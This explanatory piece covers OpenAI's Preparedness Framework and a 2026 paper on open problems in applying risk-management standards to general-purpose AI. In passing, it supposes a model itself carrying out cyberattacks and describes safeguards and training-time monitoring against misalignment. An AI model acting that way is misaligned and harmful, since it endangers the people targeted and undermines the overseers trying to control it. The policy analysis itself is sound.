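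A category named after an outcome is less helpful for choosing a defence, because the same outcome can have different sources. A cyberattack can come from a criminal using the model or from the model itself. If each source accounted for half of the risk, perfect identity checks would still leave the half that comes from the model. OpenAI's cyber category therefore requires safeguards against both at the High level.

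A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that cyber is the only category in the framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. In self-improvement, the High level requires only strong security, even though OpenAI connects this area with keeping human control over AI. However, the framework lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response if a model can act alone for long periods and is High in any tracked area. Since August, OpenAI has also monitored advanced models more widely during training, which reduces the gap in practice.

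### What the standards still lack

Companies could also rely on general risk management standards, which engineers have used for years in fields such as medical devices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because most existing standards for AI risk address systems with a limited purpose and largely predate general-purpose models.

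Standards usually require a company to first state what its product is for, who will use it and under what conditions. The maker of a machine that reads X-rays can do this fairly well, but the developer of a language model can't list every use, because customers keep inventing new ones and other companies build the model into their own products.

The standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company that buys insurance against lawsuits reduces its own financial uncertainty, but its customers are no safer. Ziosi and colleagues mostly follow the safety definition, and they don't count passing a loss to someone else as reducing risk.

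They sort the unsolved problems into three types, because each type needs a different kind of work:

- Scientists or engineers don't yet agree on an answer. The difficulty of measuring harmful manipulation before release is probably an example.
- A new practice conflicts with established risk management. OpenAI's rule about lowering safeguards after a rival's release might belong here, since a competitor's behaviour doesn't make a given level of harm more acceptable.
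- People agree on what to do but don't do it fully. Before the July incident, OpenAI already monitored its highest-risk work, but not all the training and other runs in which models used tools.

More research could help with the first type. The second needs discussion between AI developers and standards writers. For the third, a regulator may have to check what companies actually do.

Ziosi and colleagues examine how organisations plan for, identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, rather than starting from a fixed list of them. The problems they identify can therefore affect work on both weapons risk and discrimination. They don't propose solutions, and they warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to describe them.
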